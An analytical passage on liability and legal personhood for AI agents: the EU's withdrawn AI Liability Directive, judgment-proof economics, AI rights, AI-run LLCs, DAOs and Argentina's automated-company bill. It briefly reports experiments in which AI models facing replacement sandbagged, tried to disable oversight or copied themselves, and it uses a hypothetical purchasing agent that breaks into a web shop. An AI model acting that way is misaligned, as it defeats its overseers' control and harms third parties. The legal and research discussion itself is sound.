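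Parliament asked the Commission for a regulation that would apply directly in every member state, and attached a draft. Operators of high-risk AI systems would be strictly liable and would have to take out insurance. They could avoid liability only by proving *force majeure*, an extraordinary outside event. Compensation would be capped at €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for damage to property or certain serious economic losses. If several people were harmed in the same incident, they would share that amount.

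A cap limits what victims can recover, which is also a drawback of an electronic person with its own fund. Under the draft, however, an insured business would owe the money, and the limit would not depend on how much someone had chosen to put into a fund.

For all other AI systems, the operator would be liable unless it proved that it was not at fault. It could do this by showing that it had chosen a suitable system, monitored it and installed the available updates. It could not argue that the system had acted autonomously, a defence that California's AB 316 now bars. If an outsider had tampered with the system and could not be found or could not pay, the operator would have to pay instead, which would have helped many victims of prompt injection.

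Like the 2017 resolution, this one was only a request.

### The AI Liability Directive

The Commission responded on 28 September 2022 with a more modest proposal, the AI Liability Directive. The Commission left out strict liability for operators and promised to reconsider it five years after the new rules took effect. Victims would still have to rely on their own country's fault rules, but the directive would make it easier to prove their case in two ways.

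A court could order a company to disclose evidence about a high-risk AI system suspected of causing damage. If the company refused, the court would presume that it had breached the relevant duty of care.

The other aid was a presumption of causality between a person's carelessness and a machine's act. The claimant would have to show that the defendant had breached a duty meant to prevent this kind of damage, that the breach had probably influenced what the AI system did, and that the system's behaviour had caused the damage. The court would then presume that the breach had caused the system's behaviour, unless the defendant proved otherwise. For systems that were not high-risk, the presumption would apply only if the court found it excessively difficult for the claimant to prove that connection.

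Suppose the wholesaler in the purchasing case had ignored warnings in its AI agent's logs. The web shop could prove that this was careless, but it might struggle to show that heeding the warnings would have prevented the break-in. Under the presumption, the wholesaler would have to show that heeding them would not have prevented it, perhaps because the agent got in and destroyed the records within seconds.

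The proposed AI Liability Directive was wider than the 2024 Product Liability Directive because companies as well as individuals could have used its rules, for any loss recognised by their national law. It would also have covered harms that product liability leaves out, such as discrimination, as Agence Europe's *AI liability directive should be extended and include strict liability* notes. That article reports on a September 2024 study for Parliament, which recommended broader rules. According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, the study proposed including general-purpose AI, combining fault with strict liability, and turning the directive into a regulation on all software.

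### Why the Commission withdrew it

In February 2025 the Commission announced in its work programme that it would withdraw the proposal. Its stated reason was "No foreseeable agreement", according to IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration*. The Commission formally withdrew the proposal in October.

Voss, who was in charge of the proposal in Parliament, suspected that industry lobbyists were behind the decision. He rejected the argument that the AI Act made the directive unnecessary, on the grounds that the Act tries to prevent harm, while liability rules apply after harm has happened. Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn* reports that he also warned of a "Wild West".

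The official reason was at least partly true. National governments had shown little enthusiasm, and Parliament was divided too. Its Internal Market Committee called the directive premature and unnecessary, with support from Voss's own political group. The Commission had also made simplifying EU law a priority. IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, wanted the AI Act fully in force before anyone rewrote the liability rules.

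In a July 2025 study for the Legal Affairs Committee, Bertolini found both the withdrawn AI liability proposal and the new Product Liability Directive inadequate. He recommended strict liability for high-risk AI systems, according to Inside Privacy's *European Parliament study recommends strict liability regime for high risk AI systems*. But on 3 December the committee voted overwhelmingly against challenging the withdrawal in court. Bertuzzi (2025) explains in *Withdrawal of AI liability proposal won't face challenge by EU lawmakers* that the centre-right opposed a lawsuit and the progressive members gave it up to protect their chances in another case.

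### The debate in 2026

The break-ins of summer 2026 revived the argument. In a debate on 22 October, Socialist and Green members of Parliament demanded new liability rules. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said that people hold the manufacturer liable when a phone charger explodes, and asked that AI companies be treated the same way. The Product Liability Directive already does roughly this for defective products on the market. Her more important demand was a law that also covers development and testing, since the OpenAI break-in happened during a test. Stanciuc (2026) also reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Sam Altman has floated a similar idea for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

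Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full set of rules. Commissioner Jozef Síkela defended the withdrawal, saying that the Commission had supported the directive but had met "a big reluctance" among national governments (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*). He said the AI Act and the Product Liability Directive cover parts of the problem.

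The Commission had announced no replacement by late November. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it was instead using its powers under the AI Act to ask OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed.

### The web shop under the abandoned rules

Parliament's 2020 draft would have helped the web shop most. It covered damage to companies' property, and the shop's loss of €300,000 is well below the €1 million cap. If purchasing agents had counted as high-risk, the wholesaler, as operator, would have had to pay even without proof of carelessness. Otherwise, to avoid liability, it would have had to prove that it had chosen and monitored its AI agent properly. In either case, the shop would have had to persuade a court that its records were property.

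The AI Liability Directive would have helped the shop less. The AI Act limits the high-risk label to uses such as hiring, credit scoring and policing, and a purchasing agent is probably not one of them, so the shop could not have used the directive to get the wholesaler's logs. The shop would also have had to prove carelessness to benefit from the presumption of causality, so it would have lost against a careful wholesaler.

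Its withdrawal therefore did not create the shop's main difficulty, but it left the shop without help in proving a claim against a careless wholesaler. The EU has no common rules on fault liability for AI, as Baker McKenzie points out, so what evidence the shop can demand and who has to prove what depend on which country's law applies.

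## Could a limited legal person pay for the harm it causes?

The main objection to electronic persons was that a claim against a machine is worth only as much as the money available to pay it. Legal scholars were working on that problem well before the European Parliament considered it in 2017. They have designed limited legal persons with very different capacities. Under some of these designs, the AI system never pays, because an insurer or the business the system works for owes the debt.

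### An AI trustee

In *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences* (1992), one of the earliest papers on the subject, the American legal scholar Lawrence Solum asked whether an AI system could serve as a trustee, who owns and manages property for someone else's benefit. He imagined this happening gradually. At first a program advises a human trustee on investments. Later it does so well that the human hardly ever overrules it. Finally, someone setting up a trust leaves out the human, to save the fee and avoid the risk that a human trustee will steal the money.

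An AI trustee would need the capacity to own the trust's property, make contracts about it and appear in court on the trust's behalf, but it would not need any wealth of its own. A human trustee who breaches his duties must make good the loss from his own money, which an AI trustee without wealth could not do. Solum proposed insurance to compensate the beneficiaries. AI trustees might be cheaper to insure than human ones if they made fewer mistakes.

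This suits a simple trust quite well, because the trust already holds the property and a written document tells the trustee what to do with it. In most American states, someone whom a trustee injures while running the trust can also claim against the trust's assets. But a purchasing agent that breaks into a web shop's computer system is very different from Solum's example. The shop never chose to deal with the agent, and the size of its loss doesn't depend on how much money anyone has set aside.

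### Power to bind a principal, but no assets

In *Digital Personhood?* (2018), the German legal theorist Gunther Teubner rejected full personality for AI agents because they act for people and companies, not in their own interest. He proposed partial legal capacity instead. An AI agent could make declarations that bind its principal, as a human legal agent does, but it would have no assets and no general rights. The law would treat the AI agent's misconduct as a wrong, and the principal would answer for it.

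Under this design the principal always pays. The wholesaler would owe the supplier €60,000 if the AI agent appeared to have authority, and it would owe the web shop €300,000 on much the same basis as if an employee had broken in. Teubner would give the AI agent just enough legal status to commit a wrong, which removes the main obstacle to vicarious liability.

Gervais and Nay would reply that courts can attribute the act to the principal without giving the software any legal status. The difference matters little to the shop, because under either approach it can claim against everything the wholesaler owns, rather than a separate fund that could run out. But Teubner's design works only if the victim can find the principal and the principal has money. Like the agency approach to contracts, it can also leave a supplier with nobody to claim against if the AI agent acted without authority.

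### An entity with its own fund

The design closest to paragraph 59 of Parliament's resolution gives the AI agent a fund, like the Roman peculium except that the agent would own it. The agent could hold assets, make contracts and defend claims in court. The fund or its insurer would pay for harm the agent caused, and the victim would bear any loss the fund and insurance could not cover, unless the law also allowed a claim against the humans.

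Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), mostly researchers at Google DeepMind, defend something of this kind in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*. Like Kurki, they see legal personality as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can separate, so an AI agent could face sanctions without getting a vote. They compare the agent to a ship that a court seizes when the owner is out of reach. A court could take the agent's operating capital to pay a judgment, or "arrest" its software. But a ship is valuable in itself, and its owner usually wants it back. Seizing a copy of a program would help the web shop as little as noxal surrender, so the shop's claim would depend on the capital.

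Baeyaert (2025), in *Beyond Personhood*, accepts only a limited form of recognition that leaves ultimate liability with humans. Like the EESC, he worries about moral hazard. His version protects victims better, because if the fund can't cover the harm, they can claim the rest from the humans liable. It also removes most of what would attract a business to the idea.

The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the body that reviews the law of England and Wales, gives reasons for and against granting AI systems legal personality. Personality could fill gaps in liability and encourage innovation by separating developers from the liabilities of their systems, and it might even encourage AI systems themselves to develop safely. But AI systems could become "liability shields", and letting them hold enough money to be worth suing would be complicated. The innovation and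 shield arguments describe the same effect. A developer that no longer has to worry about liability may well invest more, but somebody else then bears the risk.

The Commission also considers what a legislature would have to decide next, including which AI systems should qualify as legal persons. A spam filter presumably should not, but it is hard to say how much autonomy, awareness or intentionality would be enough. If AI persons had owners, the owners might want limited liability, which English law treats as a privilege. To get it, a company must register with the state, name its directors and the people who control it, and file annual accounts. The Commission thinks AI persons would probably need similar rules. Courts would still have to decide how careful an AI person must be when it is better than a human professional at some tasks and worse at others.

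The Commission doubted that any existing AI system was advanced enough to warrant personality. It made no proposals, and none seems to have followed. The paper mentions a pending project on product liability that will partly deal with AI, and this may matter more to victims. The Commission doubts that Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987 applies to software, so the maker of a software-only AI agent is probably not strictly liable there at present.

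### The judgment-proof problem

A defendant is judgment-proof if it has too few assets to pay the damages a court might award. The economist Steven Shavell showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that victims then receive less compensation after an accident, and that accidents become more likely because someone who cannot lose more than they own has less reason to be careful.

Suppose the purchasing agent is a limited legal person and strictly liable for what it does. Precautions costing €2,000 a year would cut the yearly chance of a €300,000 loss from 2% to 1%. They reduce the expected harm from €6,000 to €3,000, so they are worth taking. But whoever runs the entity will compare their cost with what the entity itself stands to lose. On purely financial grounds, it takes the precautions only if

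C < (p₀ − p₁) × A

where C is their yearly cost, p₀ and p₁ are the chances of the loss without and with them, and A is the entity's assets, up to the size of the loss. An entity with €50,000 saves 1% of €50,000, which is €500, so it does not spend the €2,000.

| Entity's assets | Yearly saving from precautions | Worth €2,000 to the entity? | Unpaid part of a €300,000 loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| €50,000 | €500 | No | €250,000 |
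| €100,000 | €1,000 | No | €200,000 |
| €200,000 | €2,000 | Breaks even | €100,000 |
| €300,000 | €3,000 | Yes | €0 |

The entity needs €200,000 before the precautions are worth their cost to it, and even then the shop would still lose €100,000. A legislature that set the minimum fund just high enough to make entities careful would still leave some victims with large losses.

Fault liability changes the first of these figures. A careful entity owes nothing, so taking precautions removes its entire 2% risk of having to pay, rather than half of it. Precautions therefore become worthwhile once the entity has more than €100,000. However, the shop gets no compensation from an entity that was careful.

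Shavell also pointed out that judgment-proof parties engage in too much risky activity. The entity with €50,000 takes no precautions and, on average, causes €6,000 of harm a year but pays only €1,000 in damages. A business that gains only €1,500 a year from the AI agent will therefore keep using it.

### When compulsory insurance helps

Legislatures often deal with judgment-proof defendants by requiring them to buy insurance, as they do with drivers. If the AI entity had to insure for the full €300,000, a fair premium, ignoring the insurer's costs and profit, would be €6,000 a year without the precautions and €3,000 with them. If the insurer can see which entities take the precautions, it can charge them less. The entity then spends €2,000 on precautions to save €3,000 in premiums, and the shop receives full compensation if the precautions fail.

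If the insurer cannot see whether an entity takes the precautions, it has to charge every entity the same premium. The precautions then cost €2,000 without lowering the premium, so no entity takes them, and the premium settles at €6,000. The shop still gets its money, but the chance of a break-in stays at 2%. Insurance can even increase the risk. An uninsured entity with €250,000 would take the precautions because they save it €2,500 a year, but it would stop if an insurer that could not check covered the whole loss.

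Insurers normally respond by leaving part of each loss with the customer. In this example that part would have to be at least €200,000, more than an entity with €50,000 can pay. Insurers can also raise the premium after a claim, but this has little effect if the owner can close the entity and open another the next day.

An insurer could check whether a purchasing agent has a hard spending limit, which websites it can log in to and whether anyone reads its logs. It would find it much harder to judge what the model has learned in training, and the developer might change the model the following week. Compulsory insurance would therefore probably do more to make deployers careful than to make developers careful, unless insurers could recover payouts from a developer whose model was at fault.

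Li, Faure and Havu (2022), in *Liability Rules for AI-Related Harm*, share this concern with incentives. They expect that AI systems will not be fully autonomous for the foreseeable future, and conclude that liability rules should give the humans involved a reason to reduce harm. The conclusion does not really depend on that forecast, because some person or company still trains the purchasing agent and decides what it can access, however autonomous it becomes.

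### "Robot, Inc."

The German law professor Gerhard Wagner compared AI persons with companies in *Robot, Inc.* (2019). Like Bryson and her colleagues, he accepted that the law can make a robot a legal person, but he expected this would mainly protect the manufacturers and users who would otherwise have to pay. He therefore thought a robot would need either minimum assets or compulsory insurance, so that manufacturers and users could not pass the risk on to victims.

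Somebody has to provide that money. If the manufacturer does, it will charge more for the robot. If users do, they will pay less for a robot that is expensive to insure. Either way, the cost falls on the people the law could have made liable instead.

Wagner did see one possible use for making a robot liable. It would give victims a single defendant, which Bertolini and Episcopo also wanted. When a user combines hardware and software from different companies, a victim may not be able to tell which part failed. Many AI agents are built this way, with a model from one company, tools from several others and instructions from the deployer.

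### Many thin entities, one model

Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank published an economic model of AI persons in November 2026. According to the abstract in *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (Solum, 2026), he treats legal personality as a grant of limited liability and asks when it is compatible with efficient care, meaning precautions that are worth what they cost. He finds that AI entities differ from ordinary companies in ways that make the judgment-proof problem worse.

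AI entities cost almost nothing to create, so an owner can divide its activity among many of them. Suppose a law requires €10,000 of capital for every purchasing agent, and a business runs thirty. If it keeps them all in one entity, that entity has €300,000 and can pay the web shop in full. If it creates thirty entities, the total capital is the same, but the shop can reach only the €10,000 held by the entity that broke in. Precautions would save that entity just €100 a year. A fixed minimum capital per entity would make splitting more expensive, but if it were high enough to cover a €300,000 loss, few small businesses could afford an AI entity.

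Many entities also run on the same model, so a single defect can cause harm through all of them at once, which is a serious problem for insurers. An insurer might cover 1,000 entities, each with a 1% chance a year of causing a €300,000 loss. If the losses are independent, it can expect about ten claims a year, will very rarely see more than twenty, and can pay them out of premiums of €3,000 per entity. If all the losses come from one shared defect, it will probably have no claims for decades and then owe €300 million in a single year. The average annual loss is the same, but a year's premiums come to €3 million, or 1% of what the insurer would owe.

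A deployer can do little about a defect in the model, so the developer's incentives matter most. Zucca points out that under current rules the developer bears only a small fraction of the harm its defects cause. He compares this to securitisation, in which a bank bundles loans and sells them to investors. A bank that sells all the risk has less reason to check whether the borrowers can repay. Zucca likens the developer to the bank and the victims to the investors, except that the victims never chose the investment and cannot price it.

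Financial rules require the seller in a securitisation to keep at least 5% of the risk. Zucca notes that this rule has a different purpose, but uses it to show how far existing practice is from what his model requires. If an AI entity has €50,000 and causes a €300,000 loss through a defect in the AI model, a 5% share of the unpaid €250,000 would cost the developer €12,500. Under Zucca's model, the developer would have to bear nearly all of the €250,000. If nobody can observe how much safety work the developer does, it should bear the full €300,000.

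He also criticises how regulators decide how much capital is enough. European insurers must hold enough to survive 99.5% of years, so the test can miss a shared failure with a 0.4% chance of happening in a given year. Reducing that chance to 0.1% would spare many victims but might not lower the required capital at all. Such rules can provide almost no reward for preventing rare shared failures.

Zucca does not conclude that AI personality can never work. He sets three conditions:

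- The law adds together the liabilities of all the AI entities under common control.
- Developers are liable for the harm that defects in their models cause, and hold capital to pay for it.
- Regulators judge capital rules by the incentives they create as well as by whether entities stay solvent.

These conditions are demanding, and the second would go well beyond the EU's Product Liability Directive, under which the web shop has no claim. They also bring back much of the liability that personality was meant to limit. A business could no longer protect itself by splitting up its AI agents, and the developer would pay for its own defects. The AI entity would still cap what a deployer could lose through bad luck and give victims a named defendant, but most of the incentive to be careful would come from ordinary company liability.

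### Giving the AI something to lose

All these incentives act on humans. The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein think the law could also deter AI systems themselves, provided it gave them rights first. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein 2026) is mainly about catastrophic conflict between humans and AI, but its argument bears directly on whether fining an AI agent makes sense.

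Today the owner of an AI system may delete it, retrain it and keep everything it earns. If the system has goals of its own, it already expects the worst outcome for itself, so the threat of damages gives it no further reason to avoid harm. Cheong and colleagues made a similar observation about AI agents and treated it as a reason not to hold them liable. Salib and Goldstein treat it as a reason to let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue people who wrong them. Courts could then take money from an AI system in proportion to its offence, and could bar it from certain kinds of business, as a dishonest lawyer can be barred from practice.

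Salib and Goldstein support this with a game between humans and AIs. Each side can attack the other or leave it alone, and shutting an AI system down or retraining it counts as an attack. If neither attacks, each gets 3,000 points. If both attack, each gets 1,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. The exact numbers are arbitrary, but the payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and end up worse off than if neither had.

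A simple right not to be deleted does not reliably solve this. Continuing to exploit AI systems but treating them a little better works only if they get more than the 1,000 they could have by fighting and humans keep more than the 3,000 they would have by leaving the AI systems alone. This is possible with 5,000 to divide, but not if a one-sided attack is worth only 3,999. AI systems would also have reason to doubt that humans would keep honouring a right when doing so left humans worse off.

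Contracts are different because both sides gain from them. An AI system might design a vaccine in return for computing power to use as it likes. In the model, each completed trade gives each side 3 points, and an attack ends all future trade. After 1,667 trades, each side has more than the 5,000 points it could have seized by attacking, so both do better by continuing to trade.

### What the argument assumes

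Salib and Goldstein write about systems more capable than a purchasing agent, ones that can plan over the long term and could replace human labour across much of the economy. They assume that these systems will have goals that conflict with ours, will predict how others behave, and will be powerful enough to be dangerous but not so powerful that they have nothing to gain from humans. The systems must also respond rationally to gains and losses, though they need not be conscious.

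There is some evidence for goals of this kind. Salib and Goldstein cite experiments in which AI models, told that systems with different goals would replace them, made deliberate mistakes, tried to disable oversight or tried to copy themselves to other servers. These experiments suggest that a model may act to protect a goal it has been given, but they do not show that the risk of losing money in court would make it more careful. The purchasing agent's goal, if it has one, is to buy stock, and it may have no use for money beyond that. O'Keefe and colleagues would train AI agents to follow the law directly, which does not require them to care about money.

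The arithmetic also depends on future trades keeping nearly all their value. Salib and Goldstein assume that a trade in the distant future is worth as much as one today, and write that dropping this assumption would generally just mean that more trades were needed. But if each trade is worth 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3 ÷ 0.001, or 3,000 points, which is less than the 5,000 from attacking. Trading is worth more than attacking only if the value falls by less than 0.06% from one trade to the next. That may be realistic if humans and AI systems trade thousands of times a day, but not if they make a few large deals a year.

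Even when trade is worth more, mutual attack remains a stable outcome, because a side that expects an attack does better by attacking too. Salib and Goldstein accept this, but they think granting rights would help by signalling that humans intend to cooperate.

They also take seriously the objection that rights would make AI systems more powerful. An AI system could use its earnings to buy weapons or political influence, or to improve itself until it no longer needed humans. They would therefore attach duties to the rights, such as a ban on self-improvement without human oversight and a duty to disclose information to regulators. Penalties would depend on how much a breach helped the AI system gain power, even if the breach had not yet hurt anybody. They would not grant rights to privacy, self-improvement or unlimited copying.

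They conclude that, with these limits, rights are more likely to reduce the danger than to increase it. This conclusion depends heavily on their assumption that conflict with such systems is practically certain without rights. For anyone who expects developers to learn to control these systems, or to give them goals that fit ours, granting rights would bring much less benefit and the same risk of making the systems stronger.

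Copying also complicates fines. A court has to know which AI agent it is fining, but Salib and Goldstein leave open how to tell one AI system from another, and their model treats all AIs as a single player. If thousands of copies share the same goal, bankrupting one may barely affect what the rest can achieve.

The judgment-proof problem would also remain. Suppose the purchasing agent did care about its money and had €50,000. Like any other owner of €50,000, it would save only €500 by taking precautions that cost €2,000. A richer AI agent would have more reason to be careful, but it could also do more damage. Barring an AI agent from its trade might be a better deterrent, because the agent could lose years of future earnings as well as its savings, but this would not compensate the web shop.

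Giving an AI agent rights could leave the shop worse off. An agent that owns property, chooses its contracts and keeps its earnings looks less like the wholesaler's tool or employee and more like an independent contractor. The wholesaler would not normally be liable for harm caused by an independent contractor. Unless the law provided otherwise, the shop might be able to sue an AI agent with €50,000 but lose its best argument for making the wholesaler pay €300,000.

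## Can an AI agent already run or own a company?

The American law professor Shawn Bayern thinks the law doesn't need to change for AI systems to own property and make contracts, because a company can already do both and software can control the company. Salib and Goldstein would change the law to let AI systems do both, and Lifeboat Foundation's *Your Software Could Have More Rights Than You* notes that most people assume such a change is necessary.

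A company's directors can follow an AI agent's advice on every decision, but it is harder for the agent to hold a formal position itself. Delaware, where most large American companies are registered, requires every director of a corporation to be human, and a British company needs at least one human director. The limited liability company (LLC), a simpler form popular with small American businesses, has much looser rules.

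### Bayern's company without members

The owners of an LLC are its members, and they set its internal rules in an operating agreement. In articles from 2014 and 2015, Bayern described how someone could use this to give software control of a company:

1. A person registers an LLC with herself as the only member.
2. She adopts an operating agreement under which the company does whatever a particular program decides, within limits she chooses.
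3. She resigns as a member, and nobody replaces her.

The company can hold money, sign contracts and sue because it is a legal person, even though the program is not. No human has a say in what the company does. Nobody owns it either, so it keeps its profits.

The obvious objection to Bayern's plan is that the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a model statute that many states have copied, dissolves a company that has had no members for 90 days in a row. Bayern replies that an operating agreement can override this rule, because it is not on the Act's list of rules that such agreements cannot change. The Act's wording supports him, but the drafters probably had in mind a sole owner who dies, and wanted to give the heirs time to find a new member. Delaware's statute fits Bayern's plan less well, because a company there survives the loss of its last member only if someone else joins.

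Another difficulty is that an operating agreement is by definition an agreement of the members, so it is unclear whose agreement still binds a company that has none. Bayern avoids both problems by having the founder set up two LLCs, make each a member of the other, and then leave both. Each company still has a member, so the 90-day period never begins.

The lawyer Matthew Scherer argued in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2019) that courts would be unlikely to accept any of this. Bayern answered the same year, in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, that critics overestimate how easy it is to challenge a company that meets the statute's requirements. He also pointed out that the method only has to work in one state, since the others generally recognise companies formed there.

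No court appears to have ruled on such a company. Even if the method is valid, the company would have to pay annual fees and keep an address for legal papers, or the state could dissolve it. Software could hire a firm to do that, but a bank would still want to know which human it was dealing with. It would be easier to keep one human member who has promised to do as the program decides, which raises fewer legal doubts and gives the program nearly as much power.

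### LoPucki's warning

Lynn LoPucki, another American law professor, accepted Bayern's reading of the statutes and was alarmed by it. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) he predicted that companies with no human in control would do best in crime and terrorism, where they have the greatest advantage over human rivals because a program doesn't risk prison. Owning a company would also give the program an identity to trade under, so people dealing with it might never learn that no human was in charge.

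LoPucki thought governments would struggle to prevent this. He argued that software can control most types of company in most countries, and that a company can move to another jurisdiction quickly. States also compete for registration fees, so a state that bans such companies may lose them to another state. Governments often don't know who controls the companies they register. In the United States, Congress had required most small companies to report who owns or controls them, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted all companies formed in the country.

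His point about competition between states is persuasive, and Argentina is now openly competing for such companies. The prediction about crime is less persuasive, because a criminal program doesn't need a registered company, and registering one gives the police an address and perhaps a bank account to freeze.

### DAOs and the liability of their members

Some businesses already leave many of their decisions to software. In a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), programs on a blockchain (a shared record that no single party controls) carry out the organisation's rules. People buy digital tokens, which usually let them vote on changes. Most of these programs follow fixed rules and are much simpler than an AI agent, but DAOs have given courts a chance to decide who pays when a business run by code has no registered company behind it.

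American law treats people who carry on a business together for profit as a general partnership, even if they never sign or register anything. Each partner is then personally liable for all of the partnership's debts.

In *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO* (2023), users of a crypto lending service sued after a hacker tricked one of its developers and stole about $55 million. They argued that the service was careless about security and that everyone who held its voting tokens was a partner. A federal court in California found this plausible and let the claim proceed. A few months later, a successor organisation, Ooki DAO, lost a case brought by the US derivatives regulator after nobody appeared to defend it. The court in that case held that a DAO can be an unincorporated association, which the regulator can sue, and imposed a penalty of about $644,000.

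In *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2024), the court looked more closely at who counts as a partner. It allowed a claim against three large investment firms that had allegedly helped run the DAO, but dismissed the claim against a fourth because the claimant had not alleged enough involvement.

All three rulings are early or undefended, so they do not settle whether someone who holds a few tokens and never votes could be personally liable. They do suggest that when people let software run an unregistered business, courts will look for people to hold liable. Investors can avoid this by registering the business. Wyoming, for example, has let DAOs become LLCs since 2021, and their members can normally lose only what they put in.

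### Argentina's pitch for non-human corporations

Argentina's government wants to attract companies run by AI. Its deregulation minister, Federico Sturzenegger, predicted that AI agents would make up 90% of GDP within ten years and proposed letting non-human agents found companies, which current law does not allow (El Cronista, *Empresas sin humanos en Argentina*). In June 2026, President Javier Milei presented the idea of "non-human corporations" in the *Financial Times* (Brakel, 2026, *Should AIs be people too?*). *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (The Next Web, 2026) describes these corporations as entities run by AI agents or robots, with human shareholders optional.

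The government had already sent Congress a bill on 29 May, according to Marval's *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law*. The bill, Poder Ejecutivo Nacional's *Ley General de Sociedades* (2026), would replace the 1972 companies law, and most of it doesn't concern AI. It is much more cautious than the pitch.

Under Article 1, a company exists when one or more persons undertake to contribute to it. Article 10 requires the founding document to identify each of them as a human being or a legal person, and an AI agent is neither. A company does not need a human as its direct shareholder, since another company can own all its shares, as happens with ordinary subsidiaries. But the draft gives an AI agent no way to own shares.

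### Automated companies

Article 14 introduces the automated company. Any type of company can qualify if AI agents or other autonomous systems run its business and its ordinary operations need no employees or other human staff. It must declare its automated status in its articles and include the word "Automatizada" in its name, so a supplier would at least know that the company is automated.

Under the one-sentence liability rule, an automated company answers to third parties with its own assets for damage that its autonomous systems or AI agents cause. The rule doesn't mention carelessness. If courts read it literally, the company would be strictly liable for its AI agents, which would give the web shop more protection than most of the rules in Europe and the United States do. Courts might also read it more narrowly, as establishing only whose money is at stake.

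The draft does little to ensure that an automated company has any money. Shareholders choose the amount of capital, and Article 14 requires no insurance. One simple type of company can be registered within 24 hours. Public registries may not add their own conditions, so they could not require automated companies to hold a minimum fund.

Some humans remain responsible. The simple type of company needs a human legal representative, who is liable only for damage that results from intent, abuse of his powers, or a breach of the law, the articles or his instructions. According to legal commentary cited by The Next Web, directors would also be responsible for the AI systems they set up or oversee. Article 14 does not mention directors, so this responsibility would have to come from the general rules on their duties and would probably depend on what the director did wrong.

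A court must also dissolve a company whose main and continuous activity is crime, a rule that could cover LoPucki's criminal companies. The company's directors and shareholders become jointly liable for its debts, except for shareholders who can prove their good faith.

### The DAO as a type of company

The draft also makes the DAO a separate type of company. Its protocol, meaning the technical and governance rules it runs on, must be essential to the organisation. A business that merely keeps its records on a blockchain does not qualify. Members hold tokens and must be identifiable.

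A DAO needs at least one human legal representative, who is named in the public register and binds the DAO in "all acts that require human intervention". Where anti-money-laundering rules require registration, one representative must also act as compliance officer.

Each DAO also needs a promoter, who sets up the company and signs its founding document. The Next Web reports that the promoter has unlimited liability for the company's obligations at formation. Once the DAO is properly registered, it takes over those obligations, and outsiders can no longer claim them from the promoter. The rule therefore would not help someone harmed by the DAO a year later.

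Bayern's founder could not do the same thing under this part of the draft, because a DAO must always have a human representative. But that representative may not control the DAO, since the protocol could make the decisions and leave him only to sign what needs a signature.

### Harari, Suleyman and Milei

The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected that removing an accountable human from a company's decisions creates the kind of liability gap that company law is supposed to prevent. An AI cannot go to prison, so it may behave recklessly, and it may be especially good at finding loopholes. Milei had compared his plan to the Dutch East India Company, an early company with limited liability. Harari answered that the company burned down the port of Jayakarta in 1619 and then ruled the region as a private empire.

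Milei replied on 18 June in *Legal personhood for AI companies* (Oficina del Presidente, 2026), which begins by observing that Harari's own book *Sapiens* praises limited liability. Milei argues that if AI companies are riskier than others, it matters even more to know which assets a victim can claim, and that legal personality provides a pool of such assets. He adds that humans also cheat and look for loopholes, and nobody proposed abolishing companies because of that, "not even after Enron".

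Milei also argues that Harari contradicts himself by claiming both that an AI has no reason to fear punishment and that it would do anything to avoid bankruptcy, which for an AI would amount to death. Milei reasons that if the second claim is true, an AI should be more careful than a human manager. As for the Dutch East India Company, it could wage war and sign treaties only because the state had given it those powers.

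Milei is right about the Dutch company and the contradiction. But an AI that badly wanted to avoid bankruptcy might hide its losses or move its money instead of obeying the law, and current AI agents probably don't fear bankruptcy at all. Milei also misses part of Harari's point when he promises that AI companies will face the same penalties as others, because prison threatens managers, not companies.

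The argument about assets fails because the draft does not require any. A victim can already sue the business that uses an AI agent and claim against everything the business owns. A separate company for the agent's activities helps the victim only if it has money the victim could not already reach. Otherwise, the victim can more easily identify whom to sue but will find it harder to collect damages.

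Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, wrote that AI agents deserve no more legal standing than a laptop. His objection applies more to the pitch than to the draft, under which the company is the legal person and the AI agent remains something it uses, like a laptop.

### Where the bill stands

Sturzenegger defended the bill before a Senate committee on 24 June. The committee issued no report at that meeting, according to Muñoz (2026) in *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA*. It returned to the bill in August, after a pause that Ybarra (2026) compared to time in a freezer in *Senado*.

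At a hearing reported on 19 August, experts disagreed about the reform as a whole. Some praised its tools for resolving disputes between shareholders, and one asked the Senate to reject it. Officials from two provinces complained that the reform would take over their powers to register companies. The committee's chair called another session for the following week to finish hearing the experts (La Prensa, *El Senado retomó el debate sobre reforma de la Ley de Sociedades*, 2026). There appears to have been no vote since, so the bill was probably still in committee in early December. If the Senate passes it, the lower house must also vote.

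A rival bill in Argentina's lower house, the *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana (SIMOSO)*, also allows automated companies but attaches more conditions. Every automated company must always have a named human, living in the country, who answers for the lawful operation of its system. If the post stays empty for more than 30 days, directors and shareholders who tolerated the vacancy become personally liable for debts that arose during it. Larger or riskier companies must buy insurance. Every automated company must also keep records from which a court can reconstruct its automated decisions.

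The rival bill treats DAOs similarly. If a DAO operates anonymously, with no human contact and no identifiable owners, the people who in fact governed it or profited from it have unlimited liability. This resembles what American courts have been doing with partnership law.

### American states that deny AI legal personality

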